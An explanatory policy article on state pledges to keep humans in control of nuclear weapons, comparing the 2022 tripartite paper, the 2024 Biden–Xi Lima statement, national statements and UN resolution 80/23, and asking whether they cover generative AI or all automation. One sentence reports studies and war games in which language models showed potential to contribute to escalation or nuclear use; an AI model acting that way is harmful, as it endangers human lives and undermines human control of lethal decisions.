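# Should pledges of human control over nuclear weapons cover generative AI or all AI?

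## What is a nuclear human-control pledge, and which machines could it cover?

A nuclear human-control pledge is a state's public commitment to keep people in control of some or all of the steps in using nuclear weapons. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all made one in some form, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The drafters of a pledge must decide whether it protects only the human choice to fire or also human roles in reading the radar, advising the leader and sending the order. If the pledge names machines, they must also decide which ones, since "artificial intelligence", "autonomous weapon system" and "generative AI" each cover different equipment. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at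 the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states had yet to specify which actions must stay in human hands and used terms such as "human control" without a shared meaning.

### From sensor to weapon

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is military planners' name for the sensors, networks, people and procedures behind nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American version has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. There are seven steps from the first sign of an enemy missile to the explosion of a retaliating warhead, and machines have long done most of the work in several of them.

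The first is detection. American satellites pick up the infrared signal of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile in mid-flight, as Cortino and Murphy explain in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026). Automation came early to detection. By 1957 the United States and Canada had a line of fifty-seven radar stations around the Arctic Circle to watch for Soviet bombers. Around the same time, SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), one of the first computer networks, linked early warning to the centers that controlled anti-aircraft missiles and fighters.

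The next step is warning assessment, the judgment of whether the signals amount to an attack. In the American system, computers collate data from two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, and officers then confer over the result. Soviet designers left less of this judgment to people. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, recounts that the designers of the Oko warning satellites planned a visual channel that would let an operator evaluate the picture, but later dropped it. They argued that highly qualified specialists had written and repeatedly checked the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might act on emotion. In the resulting system, the threat level changes automatically. The operator reports that a warning has gone out and can argue for blocking it if he doubts it. In September 1983,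 sunlight on high clouds caused Oko to report five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a false alarm.

If a warning holds up, staff brief the leader on the situation and the options. Machine help at this stage is called decision support, and military commanders want more of it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". The European Leadership Network (2025) found that all five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty share this ambition and implicitly agree that people must make the decision itself.

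Very few people can make that decision. In the United States, only the President can. In Russia, the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase terminal called the Cheget. According to Ryabikhin, command posts receive permission to use nuclear weapons only when codes arrive from at least two of these terminals.

An order must then reach the forces, and the crews must be able to verify it. Strategic Command's operations center in Nebraska can send Emergency Action Messages to silos, bombers and submarines over satellite, radio and cable. As a last resort, American planners also prepared the Emergency Rocket Communications System of 1961, a device that a missile would carry aloft to broadcast launch codes if leaders could no longer transmit them.

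At the launch step, locks called permissive action links keep a weapon from arming or firing without the right code, and crews launch the weapon when they receive a valid order. The crews' role may shrink, because a new Russian command system would, according to Ryabikhin, send combat orders directly to the missile launchers.

After a ballistic missile is launched, an onboard computer guides it and a fuze detonates the warhead, without human control. A pledge of human control over every step would therefore be false from the start, so drafters have to choose which steps the pledge covers.

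### Kinds of software

Classical automation follows rules and formulas that its designers wrote. For example, a warning program might compute a missile's path from radar returns and raise an alarm if the path ends on home territory. Whether such software counts as AI is disputed. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe missile warning as relying on "rule-based AI". They also count expert systems, which apply a store of specialist knowledge and rules to a case, as AI. A ban on "AI" in nuclear command could therefore include or exclude Cold War-type software, depending on how AI is defined.

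With machine learning, engineers fit a model to data instead of writing the rules themselves. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, a program at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that warns of attack on North America. Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop (2025) broadly agreed that AI was already used in parts of NC3, mainly in early warning and signals processing.

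Generative AI produces new text, images, code or other content. In a nuclear setting, a language model might read intelligence reports and draft an options paper for a president's advisers. There have been so few nuclear crises that engineers have little data for training a specialized model. Su and colleagues write that this shortage pushes engineers toward large language models. They also cite studies and war games in which researchers saw a potential for such models to contribute to escalation or nuclear use.

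A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Under a partnership with OpenAI, cleared researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, test the company's reasoning models on research tasks that include nuclear scenarios. Anthropic has a classified project with the government to evaluate its model Claude in the nuclear domain. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, conclude from these partnerships and from Strategic Command's stated plans that the integration of cutting-edge AI into NC3 is very probably under way. The plans are better evidence than the partnerships, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads but do not run the warning system or transmit the President's orders.

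A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data. Such a model could write a single assessment of a satellite picture, a radar track and an intercepted message. The labels also overlap. Today's generative models are built with machine learning, and a foundation model that can write an essay can also be used only to sort radar returns into missiles and birds.

### In, on and out of the loop

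Officials usually describe the human's role in terms borrowed from conventional weapons. A human is "in the loop" when the machine cannot complete an action unless a person authorizes it. A human is "on the loop" when the machine proceeds unless the person supervising it stops it. A human is "out of the loop" when the machine acts alone. The Arms Control Association traces the definition of "in the loop" to a 2012 Pentagon text about weapons that need an operator to select and authorize each target.

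With a human in the loop, a nuclear launch requires that person's approval, whereas with a human only on the loop, the launch goes ahead unless that person stops it. Yet *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, published by The War Zone, reports that US officers held that humans must be in or at least on the loop, as if the second were only slightly weaker than the first. The officers also ruled out a machine deciding alone. The US government promises a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, but according to Cortino and Murphy, it objected to the term in a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, on the grounds that it obscures how little human interaction many commonly used weapons already have.

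The phrase "in the loop" also doesn't specify the step at which a human must be involved. A president who must approve a launch is in the loop even if software produced everything the president sees. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) examines how little such approval might be worth, using a reconstruction from declassified documents. NORAD constantly sent other command centers a message with the number of incoming missiles, to check the circuits. A faulty 47-cent chip began to insert the digit 2 into this message. Early on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed 2 submarine-launched missiles and then, eighteen seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The satellites and radars showed nothing, and NORAD gave an all-clear almost at once. Officers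 nonetheless raised the alert to the level just below the conference that brings in the President, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later, the fault recurred and the crews started their engines again.

People were in the loop throughout. Podvig concludes that their presence guarantees little, because operators follow checklists and give great weight to what a screen shows. He suspects that it may not matter much whether AI or an older system produces the display. A more favorable reading is that officers overruled the false numbers and nobody launched anything. The fault lay in a communications chip that no one would call AI, and it entered at the warning step, well before any decision.

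### Perimeter

The best-known case of near-automatic retaliation is also older than modern AI. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, to guarantee a counterstrike if an attack killed the leadership and cut its links to the forces. Some facts about it are well established. Ryabikhin, citing the Russian defense ministry's website, says it was introduced in 1986 (other accounts say 1985). General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that it existed and was still on duty. How it sends orders is also fairly well known. Command missiles would fly over the country and radio the launch order to the surviving forces, much as the American rocket system would have done.

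The trigger for those command missiles is far less certain. The fullest account comes from Valery Yarynich, who helped build the system, as reported by the journalist Nicholas Thompson. As ABC News summarized it in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, officials first had to switch Perimeter on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the program tried to contact political and military leaders, and if it could not reach them, it determined that it was time to retaliate. In Yarynich's account, launch authority then passed to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, and the machine did not fire the missiles itself. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, retelling Thompson's article, describes one man there with a launch button; another account describes three duty officers.

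In interviews collected in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), former Soviet officials contradicted one another about whether the Soviet Union had a system that could launch nuclear missiles automatically. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that it had one which, once activated in a crisis, would launch all missiles in response to signals of light, radioactivity and overpressure. Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said that the Soviets had considered automatic triggers but rejected them as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, deputy director of a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed an automatic version but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

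Analysts at RAND call Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leadership. That description would fit with or without a crew in the bunker. The semi-automatic version seems better supported, since Yarynich worked on the system and two of the other witnesses say that Soviet leaders refused the fully automatic one. But Ryabikhin says that Perimeter's characteristics remain unknown. He also repeats an unconfirmed claim that its central component runs on AI software. In a 1980s system, that would most likely have meant hand-written rules, and the sequence Yarynich described is a chain of if-then tests.

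The timing of the human decision may be a harder problem for drafters than the number of officers in the bunker. A leader who switches Perimeter on chooses to do so before knowing whether an attack will come. Yarynich saw this as a safeguard, because a leader who is sure of retaliation need not fire on a doubtful warning. Someone else could as reasonably call it handing the decision over in advance.

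### Two axes of scope

Pledges and bills differ in which steps and which machines they cover. Those that cover the fewest steps apply only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the 2024 US–China statement does. Wider ones, such as the 2022 joint statement by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, also cover the actions that inform the decision and carry it out. The machines covered may be generative AI only, all machine learning, or whatever the drafters define as AI. Technology-neutral wording, which states what humans must do without naming a kind of machine, can apply to any device.

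A pledge can cover many technologies but few of the steps in a nuclear decision, or the reverse. Even the broadest ban on AI would not cover the chip that failed in June 1980, but a technology-neutral promise about the actions that inform a decision would cover the step it corrupted. A ban on generative AI in nuclear command would cover a language model that drafts the President's options, while a promise about the decision alone would not, so long as the President still decides. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, would not be covered by a ban on generative AI or on machine learning, though a broad enough definition of AI might include its if-then rules. A promise that humans will control the decision would leave Perimeter's status unclear unless the drafters had said whether throwing a switch in advance counts as deciding.

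## What do the 2022 and 2024 statements promise, and do they mention AI?

The 2022 statement by France, the United Kingdom and the United States promises human control over the steps around a nuclear decision, while the 2024 US–China statement covers only the decision itself. Neither promise contains the term "artificial intelligence", and neither document distinguishes generative AI from older automation. The three-page 2022 paper does not mention AI, autonomy or automation. The 2024 sentence appears in a paragraph about AI, and officials and journalists soon described it as a promise that humans, not AI, would decide. That version is narrower, because the published sentence also covers machines that do not use AI.

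### The 2022 working paper

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their promise in one line of *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). They submitted this working paper, dated 29 July, to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference held in New York that August. Most of it covers other subjects, such as nuclear test moratoriums, the production of fissile material and Russia's nuclear rhetoric during its invasion of Ukraine. Paragraph 5 lists nine measures for reducing the risk of nuclear war. In the seventh, the governments promise "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear employment, the official term for using nuclear weapons.

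The measures listed beside the pledge of human control deal with haste and accidents. One aims to give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and weigh their options, and another to keep weapons under "persistent positive control" so that none detonates by accident or without authorization. The governments also describe human control as "consistent with long-standing policy", so by their own account they were restating an old rule.

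The word "informing" makes the promise cover the work of the officers who assess a warning and the staff who set out the options. The officers who had to judge the false alarms of June 1980 were doing work critical to informing a decision by almost any definition. The word "executing" makes the promise also cover sending the order and launching the weapon. The planned Russian system that would send combat orders straight to the missile launchers would be hard to reconcile with that part of the promise, though Russia did not join the paper.

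The rest of the wording is looser, because the governments do not define "critical". Suppose that software at a radar station discards faint returns that it classes as birds or debris, so that no officer ever sees them. If one of those returns was a missile, the filtering was critical to informing the decision, but nobody would have known at the time. A government could say that the filtering is routine and that the critical action is the officers' later conference.

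The governments also don't define "control" or "involvement". An officer is still involved even when merely acting on what a screen shows, which was Podvig's worry about the 1980 alarms. "Human" could mean any human, including the duty officers in Perimeter's bunker, if Yarynich described them correctly.

The governments' promise to "maintain" human control implies that their arrangements in 2022 already met the standard. Computers had been collating American warning data for decades, so the promise can hardly require people to do that work by hand. It makes more sense as a promise to keep the existing human checks. If so, the type of software matters less than whether it replaces those checks. A simple rule-based program that replaced the officers' conference would break the promise, but a machine-learning model could replace an older tracking program without breaking it, provided that the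 same officers still reviewed the result and could reject it.

No treaty or law makes these promises binding. The governments offered the nine measures as examples of what "the Review Conference could endorse", and the paper has no provision for inspecting command centers or otherwise checking compliance.

### From a nuclear paper to an AI declaration

About six weeks earlier, the British government had promised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It also strongly encouraged other nuclear-weapon states to make similar commitments, according to the Arms Control Association. The promise concerns who holds authority over the weapons and leaves the government free to use AI in the systems around them.

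The UK Ministry of Defence described AI broadly in a companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), as a family of technologies that let machines do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence, "especially when the machines learn from data". The word "especially" means the definition can include software that does not learn. The definition has no separate category for generative AI.

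British ministers have since repeated the sentence on nuclear weapons almost word for word. Luke Pollard's version, quoted in UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*, covers "any potential application" of AI. Lord Coaker gave the same assurance, which the outlet reported under the headline *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*. But he had promised only that political control would be maintained regardless of any use of AI.

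Britain allowed for AI in its nuclear systems in June, so it is unlikely to have promised in the July working paper to keep AI out of every action that informs a decision. It more likely promised that people would stay in charge of those actions, whether or not AI was involved.

In October 2022, the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, rewrote the formula for national use. It promised that in all cases a human would be "in the loop" for every step critical to informing or carrying out the President's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear employment. This wording specifies that the President must make the decision, and "terminate" extends the promise to decisions to stop. But "in the loop" fits launching weapons better than warning of an attack, since it is unclear what a person would be authorizing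 while computers assemble a radar picture.

This sentence doesn't mention any kind of machine either. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still treated it as a commitment about AI in *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023). It called the commitment a valuable first step but not enough, because such commitments depend on time and circumstance.

The formula then appeared in a document about AI. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI, the State Department unveiled a declaration of twelve recommended practices, described in *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in a journal of international law. One practice repeated the working paper's formula with "States should" in place of "we will", as quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on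 Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* said this provision would keep AI entirely out of nuclear employment. That overstates the provision, which requires human involvement but does not exclude AI. When an officer checks a model's assessment of a radar track, for example, both the officer and the model are involved.

No other country publicly endorsed the February version. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration (Steene and Jenks, 2023, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*). By then the negotiators had revised the text and removed the nuclear sentence. The final version, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures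 and does not mention nuclear weapons.

In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024) says the sentence was deleted because many signatories thought that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would help legitimize them. If he is right, the deletion was not due to opposition to human control. Depp writes as an outside analyst, and Steene, a Pentagon official who worked on the declaration, does not discuss the deletion in his paragraph-by-paragraph commentary with Jenks. Still, Depp's explanation fits the list of endorsers, most of which have no nuclear weapons. Depp expected the deletion to have little effect on American policy, since the Nuclear Posture Review already contained the commitment. He urged Washington to seek agreement among the five permanent members of the Security Council instead.

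The negotiators also changed the examples in the definition of AI. Both versions define AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, but the February list of examples ended with "taking action", and the final list ends with "generating recommendations". Steene and Jenks explain that the declaration applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons. Depp points out that the negotiators also added a reference to automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking it through. So a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the negotiators were thinking about machines that give advice, but they still defined AI by the tasks it performs and did not separately address models that generate text.

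In May 2024, Paul Dean, a senior U.S. arms control official, described the three-power promise as a promise about AI. He told journalists in the State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024) that only a human being would make a decision on nuclear employment. He added, "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," and noted that the United States had said so publicly with Britain and France. He also said that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. The three governments' paper did not use the word AI, however, and it also covered informing and executing the decision, which Dean did not mention.

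### The Lima statement

China made one six months later, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Each government published its own account of the meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentences immediately before and after this one, in the same paragraph, are about AI. In the first, the presidents affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and in the second, they stress the need to develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner".

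China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has nearly the same nuclear wording as the American text, except that the presidents "stressed" the need for human control rather than "affirmed" it. The wording also comes at the end of a paragraph on AI, but that paragraph mentions neither military AI nor the risks of AI systems. The ministry restored both a few hours later in its *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), where a foreign ministry spokesperson listed them among the meeting's "common understandings". The overview covers human control of the nuclear decision and caution over military AI in a single sentence.

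Of the accounts, the Chinese-language one by Han and Yang, reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, links human control most closely to AI. A single sentence covers the two countries' dialogue on AI governance, then international cooperation and AI for good, and finally human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a reader would have little reason to think that the subject had changed.

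The Lima promise covers fewer steps than the 2022 one, as it has no equivalent of "informing", "executing" or "involvement". Under its published wording, software could recommend an option and transmit the order, as long as a person made the decision in between. "The decision to use" also fits starting a nuclear exchange better than ending one, a decision the Nuclear Posture Review expressly included.

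The 2024 statement seems to cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, because it omits the wider wording that American diplomats had used since 2022. China had declined earlier in 2024 to endorse a summit text from Seoul that contained that wording, so the decision alone may have been as much as the two sides could agree on. There is still a good argument that human control requires more, because a leader who sees only what a machine has selected does not really control the decision.

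Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the sentence to reporters that day. According to the White House transcript, he called it "an important statement about the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine" and said the two countries had never made it before. He was concerned that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and he saw human control of the decision as a simple principle to start from. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing when asked why China had changed its position, and he said he had no assurance that Donald Trump, the president-elect, would carry the agreement out.

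News organizations reported Sullivan's context as part of the promise. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's Reuters report, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), has the contrast between humans and AI in its headline and opening sentence, and attributes it to the White House. The White House statement it quotes has no such contrast. The same contrast appears in DW's *Biden, Xi Jinping meet for the last time at Peru summit* (2024) and MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Chinese coverage also included the contrast. In Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which the Chinese government posted on its English website, the presidents stress "human control, instead of AI, over the decision".

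The journalists had good reason to link the sentence to AI, given where it appeared and what Sullivan said about it. But adding "not AI" changes which machines the promise covers. The published wording rules out any device that takes the decision away from people, including a rule-based launch system like the one Korobushin described. A promise that "humans, not AI" will decide would cover that system only if it were classed as AI.

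Little has happened since to settle the question. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) treats the Lima sentence as a product of the US–China dialogue on AI, which opened in Geneva in May 2024. The dialogue stalled after Trump took office, and the two governments did not agree to resume it until May 2026. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI tools in nuclear operations. It also found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control.

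| Text | What people keep | Which steps | Where AI appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, June 2022 | "human political control" | Control of the weapons "at all times" | In the same sentence |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, July 2022 | "human control and involvement" | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Nowhere in the paper |
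| U.S. Department of Defense, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" | The same actions, for the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Not in the sentence |
| February 2023 declaration, as quoted by Depp | "human control and involvement" | As in July 2022 | Throughout the declaration, but not in the sentence |
| U.S. State Department, November 2023 | No nuclear promise | None | Throughout |
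| White House, November 2024 | "human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons | In the sentences before and after |

### Does silence cover every machine?

The statements don't name any machine, perhaps because the governments meant to cover every kind, or perhaps because they never considered the matter.

The wording favors broad coverage. Both promises are about keeping human control, and people can lose control of a decision to a relay circuit as well as to a neural network. The phrase "long-standing policy" also supports broad coverage, because a policy already old in 2022 must have applied to the rule-based computers of earlier decades. But because so much of the warning work is already automated, the 2022 promise can cover every machine and still be true only if "control" and "critical" are fairly weak terms, and a government under pressure could weaken them further.

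The omission of AI in general looks more like a choice than an oversight, although the only evidence is the timing. The British government had named AI in its own nuclear promise six weeks before the working paper. In the United States, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended in January 2021 that key states affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. At least two of the three governments were therefore aware of the issue when they wrote about humans and left AI out.

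OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, four months after the working paper and about a month after the Nuclear Posture Review. Large language models already existed, but few officials would have thought they needed their own rule. The omission of generative AI from the 2022 statements is therefore weak evidence of anything, including a decision to treat all AI alike.

The two governments agreed on the Lima sentence two years after ChatGPT's release, having already held formal talks on AI. Both knew about generative AI by then, but neither singled it out, even in the sentences on AI risk and military AI, which refer to "AI systems" and "AI technology". Neither statement therefore supports a special rule for generative AI. This does not prove that the governments considered such a rule and rejected it, because a single sentence agreed between presidents has little room to distinguish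 types of software, and Sullivan presented it as a first principle.

A language model that took the launch decision would violate the Lima promise whether that promise covers all machines or only AI. The distinction matters for rule-based automatic launch systems, which a government could defend by citing Sullivan's and Dean's remarks and arguing that the promises were only ever about AI. The published words are the better guide because the governments issued them in their own names, and those words contain no exception for rule-based systems.

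The Lima sentence sets no requirements for a language model that only gives advice. The 2022 wording would also require a person to keep control of the advice. An officer might have to check every claim in the model's draft against the original reports, or might only have to read the draft quickly before passing it on. The three governments have not said which would be enough.

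## How have other governments and the United Nations worded the promise since?

Most governments that have adopted the promise since 2022 have pledged human control without mentioning AI or any other kind of machine. A December 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on nuclear command systems mentions AI but does not define it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, although seven have publicly accepted the principle behind it.

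### The Seoul blueprint

The 2022 wording reappeared at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in Seoul in September 2024. Sixty of the 100 countries attending adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024). The Arms Control Association lists the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan among the endorsers, but not Russia or India.

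The blueprint covers the same steps as the 2022 working paper. The three governments had promised to maintain human control, but the endorsers in Seoul agreed only that it is "especially crucial" to do so. A country without nuclear weapons can sign such a statement as easily as a country with them. Ten months earlier, negotiators had cut the same wording from the American-led declaration on military AI. Depp thinks they did so because many signatories objected to it. In Seoul, dozens of non-nuclear countries accepted it. Either the objection had weakened or the objectors were among the forty countries that did not endorse the blueprint.

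The blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI, although the rest of the document is almost entirely about AI. But GZERO Media described the sentence as a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control rather than AI control. Reporters added the same contrast to the Lima statement two months later.

### What the nuclear-armed governments say for themselves

The Arms Control Association has collected the more recent national statements. The American, French and Russian statements come from those governments' reports for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan's comes from its reply to resolution 79/239, the General Assembly's first on military AI. The Russian wording is an unofficial machine translation.

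| Government | Operative words | Steps covered | Machines named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, reply to resolution 79/239 | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Decisions on nuclear use | None |
| China, November 2025 white paper | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Control of the weapons | "Relevant" weapons systems |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions about nuclear weapons | None |
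| United States, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use | None |
| France, 2026 | Refers back to the 2022 formula | As in 2022 | None |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | "the field of nuclear weapons" | None |

The Trump administration kept the Biden administration's promise of a human in the loop but shortened it. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the President's decisions, and the 2026 report leaves out those four words. Omitting them might strengthen the promise, because officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it uncritical. It might also weaken the promise, because the old wording required a human for each critical action, whereas one officer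 somewhere between the sensors and the President could arguably satisfy the new one. The administration may just have wanted a shorter sentence, since it had repeated the full wording with Britain and France seven months earlier.

Russia's wording is the broadest but commits the government to the least. "The field of nuclear weapons" could include everything from radar to warhead maintenance. But a human role can be "decisive" while machines do nearly all the work, and the report adds only that the highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight. Most people would say that a leader who switched on Perimeter in a crisis had played a decisive role.

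The passage in China's white paper says that human beings must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that human control of "relevant" weapons systems should prevent unauthorized actions. Unlike the Lima statement, it does not mention the decision to use nuclear weapons. Responsibility is also a weaker requirement than control, because a government can hold a commander responsible for something that a machine did on its own. The term "weapons systems" would not naturally include a warning radar or a program that drafts options for a leader, and "relevant" lets Beijing decide which weapons it means.

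India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, used the phrase "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" in his country's statement at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. This is broader than "the decision to use nuclear weapons", because a government also decides when to raise the alert level or move warheads. Indian diplomats had used the narrower wording three months earlier, so Misri may not have intended the difference.

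Pakistan wrote that some states had already committed themselves to "meaningful" human control, but neither the 2022 formula nor the Lima sentence contains that word. Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Its reply covers only decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, whereas the Seoul blueprint, which Pakistan endorsed, also covers the actions that inform and execute those decisions.

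Later US statements have followed the wider 2022 wording, while China's white paper discussed human control in different terms. These differences do not mean that either country has abandoned the Lima statement. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association still listed it among both countries' commitments and noted no withdrawal by either.

### The General Assembly's resolution

Mexico submitted the first UN resolution on this subject to the General Assembly in October 2025. According to the United Nations' record of the draft (2025), the original sponsors were Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, none of which has nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted the draft on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

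The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control and communications systems* (2025) demands in its first operative paragraph that states keep "human control and oversight" over the systems used to command nuclear weapons, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" makes systems with AI one example within a larger group, so the paragraph also applies to command systems that contain no AI. It therefore covers Perimeter whether or not that system's software is classed as AI.

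The demand also covers more steps than any of the national promises except perhaps Russia's, because it applies to whole systems and not only to critical actions. It is less clear how much human involvement it requires. People can oversee a system without approving each thing it does, so a human on the loop would be enough for "oversight", though perhaps not for "control". The officers on duty during the false alarms of June 1980 would probably have met the Assembly's demand, but bomber crews still started their engines.

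In the second paragraph, which is narrower, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on command systems "that integrate artificial intelligence". Those policies should affirm that people will control and oversee the systems, and that "such systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly also asks governments to explain how they will put this into practice. Such explanations would be new, since most existing promises are one sentence long.

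By "initiate decisions", the drafters presumably meant that no machine should order a launch. Read literally, the phrase could also cover a warning system that raises the threat level by itself and so starts the process in which a leader must decide. Russia's early warning system has long worked that way.

The Assembly didn't define AI, so it is unclear whether the second paragraph covers rule-based systems, and commentators have had to supply their own definitions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary on the resolution from a Singaporean school of international studies, defines AI in nuclear command as systems trained on large datasets, not systems with pre-programmed rules. Under that definition, a government could leave Perimeter out of the policy that the Assembly wants it to publish. If AI includes what Mishra and Reiner call "rule-based AI", the policy would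 cover Perimeter.

In the remaining operative paragraphs, the Assembly called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on the agenda for its next session in 2026. Mexico stressed that the text created no new process and had no budgetary cost. Although the resolution uses the verb "demands", it is not legally binding, like other Assembly resolutions.

The preamble records the earlier promises with two changes. The Assembly adopts Jake Sullivan's framing by describing the Lima sentence as an affirmation made "in the context of" developing military AI. It also attributes the 2022 wording only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States signed the same paper.

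### The vote and the reasons for it

The First Committee, which handles disarmament for the Assembly, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly voted 118 to 9 in favor, again with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to a United Nations press release. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

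The three Western powers' only stated reason was that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. France gave this reason on behalf of all three in its *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on 31 October, and then repeated their 2022 promise. The resolution does have a paragraph on benefits, but it concerns the use of AI to verify disarmament and reduce risk. It does not say that AI might improve a command system, which is presumably what these governments wanted it to say.

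That seems a small reason to vote against a demand so close to their own promise, and they could have abstained over it, as Japan did. RSIS suggests that nuclear-armed states opposed the text because even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about how they should behave. The vote on a separate paragraph gives this some support, because eight countries opposed even putting the subject on the next session's agenda.

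A wider American policy may also have played a part. The United States voted for the Assembly's broader resolution on military AI in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it voted against the follow-up in 2025. The American delegation said the follow-up risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The nuclear resolution creates no such regime, but a government with that worry would have little enthusiasm for any UN work on AI.

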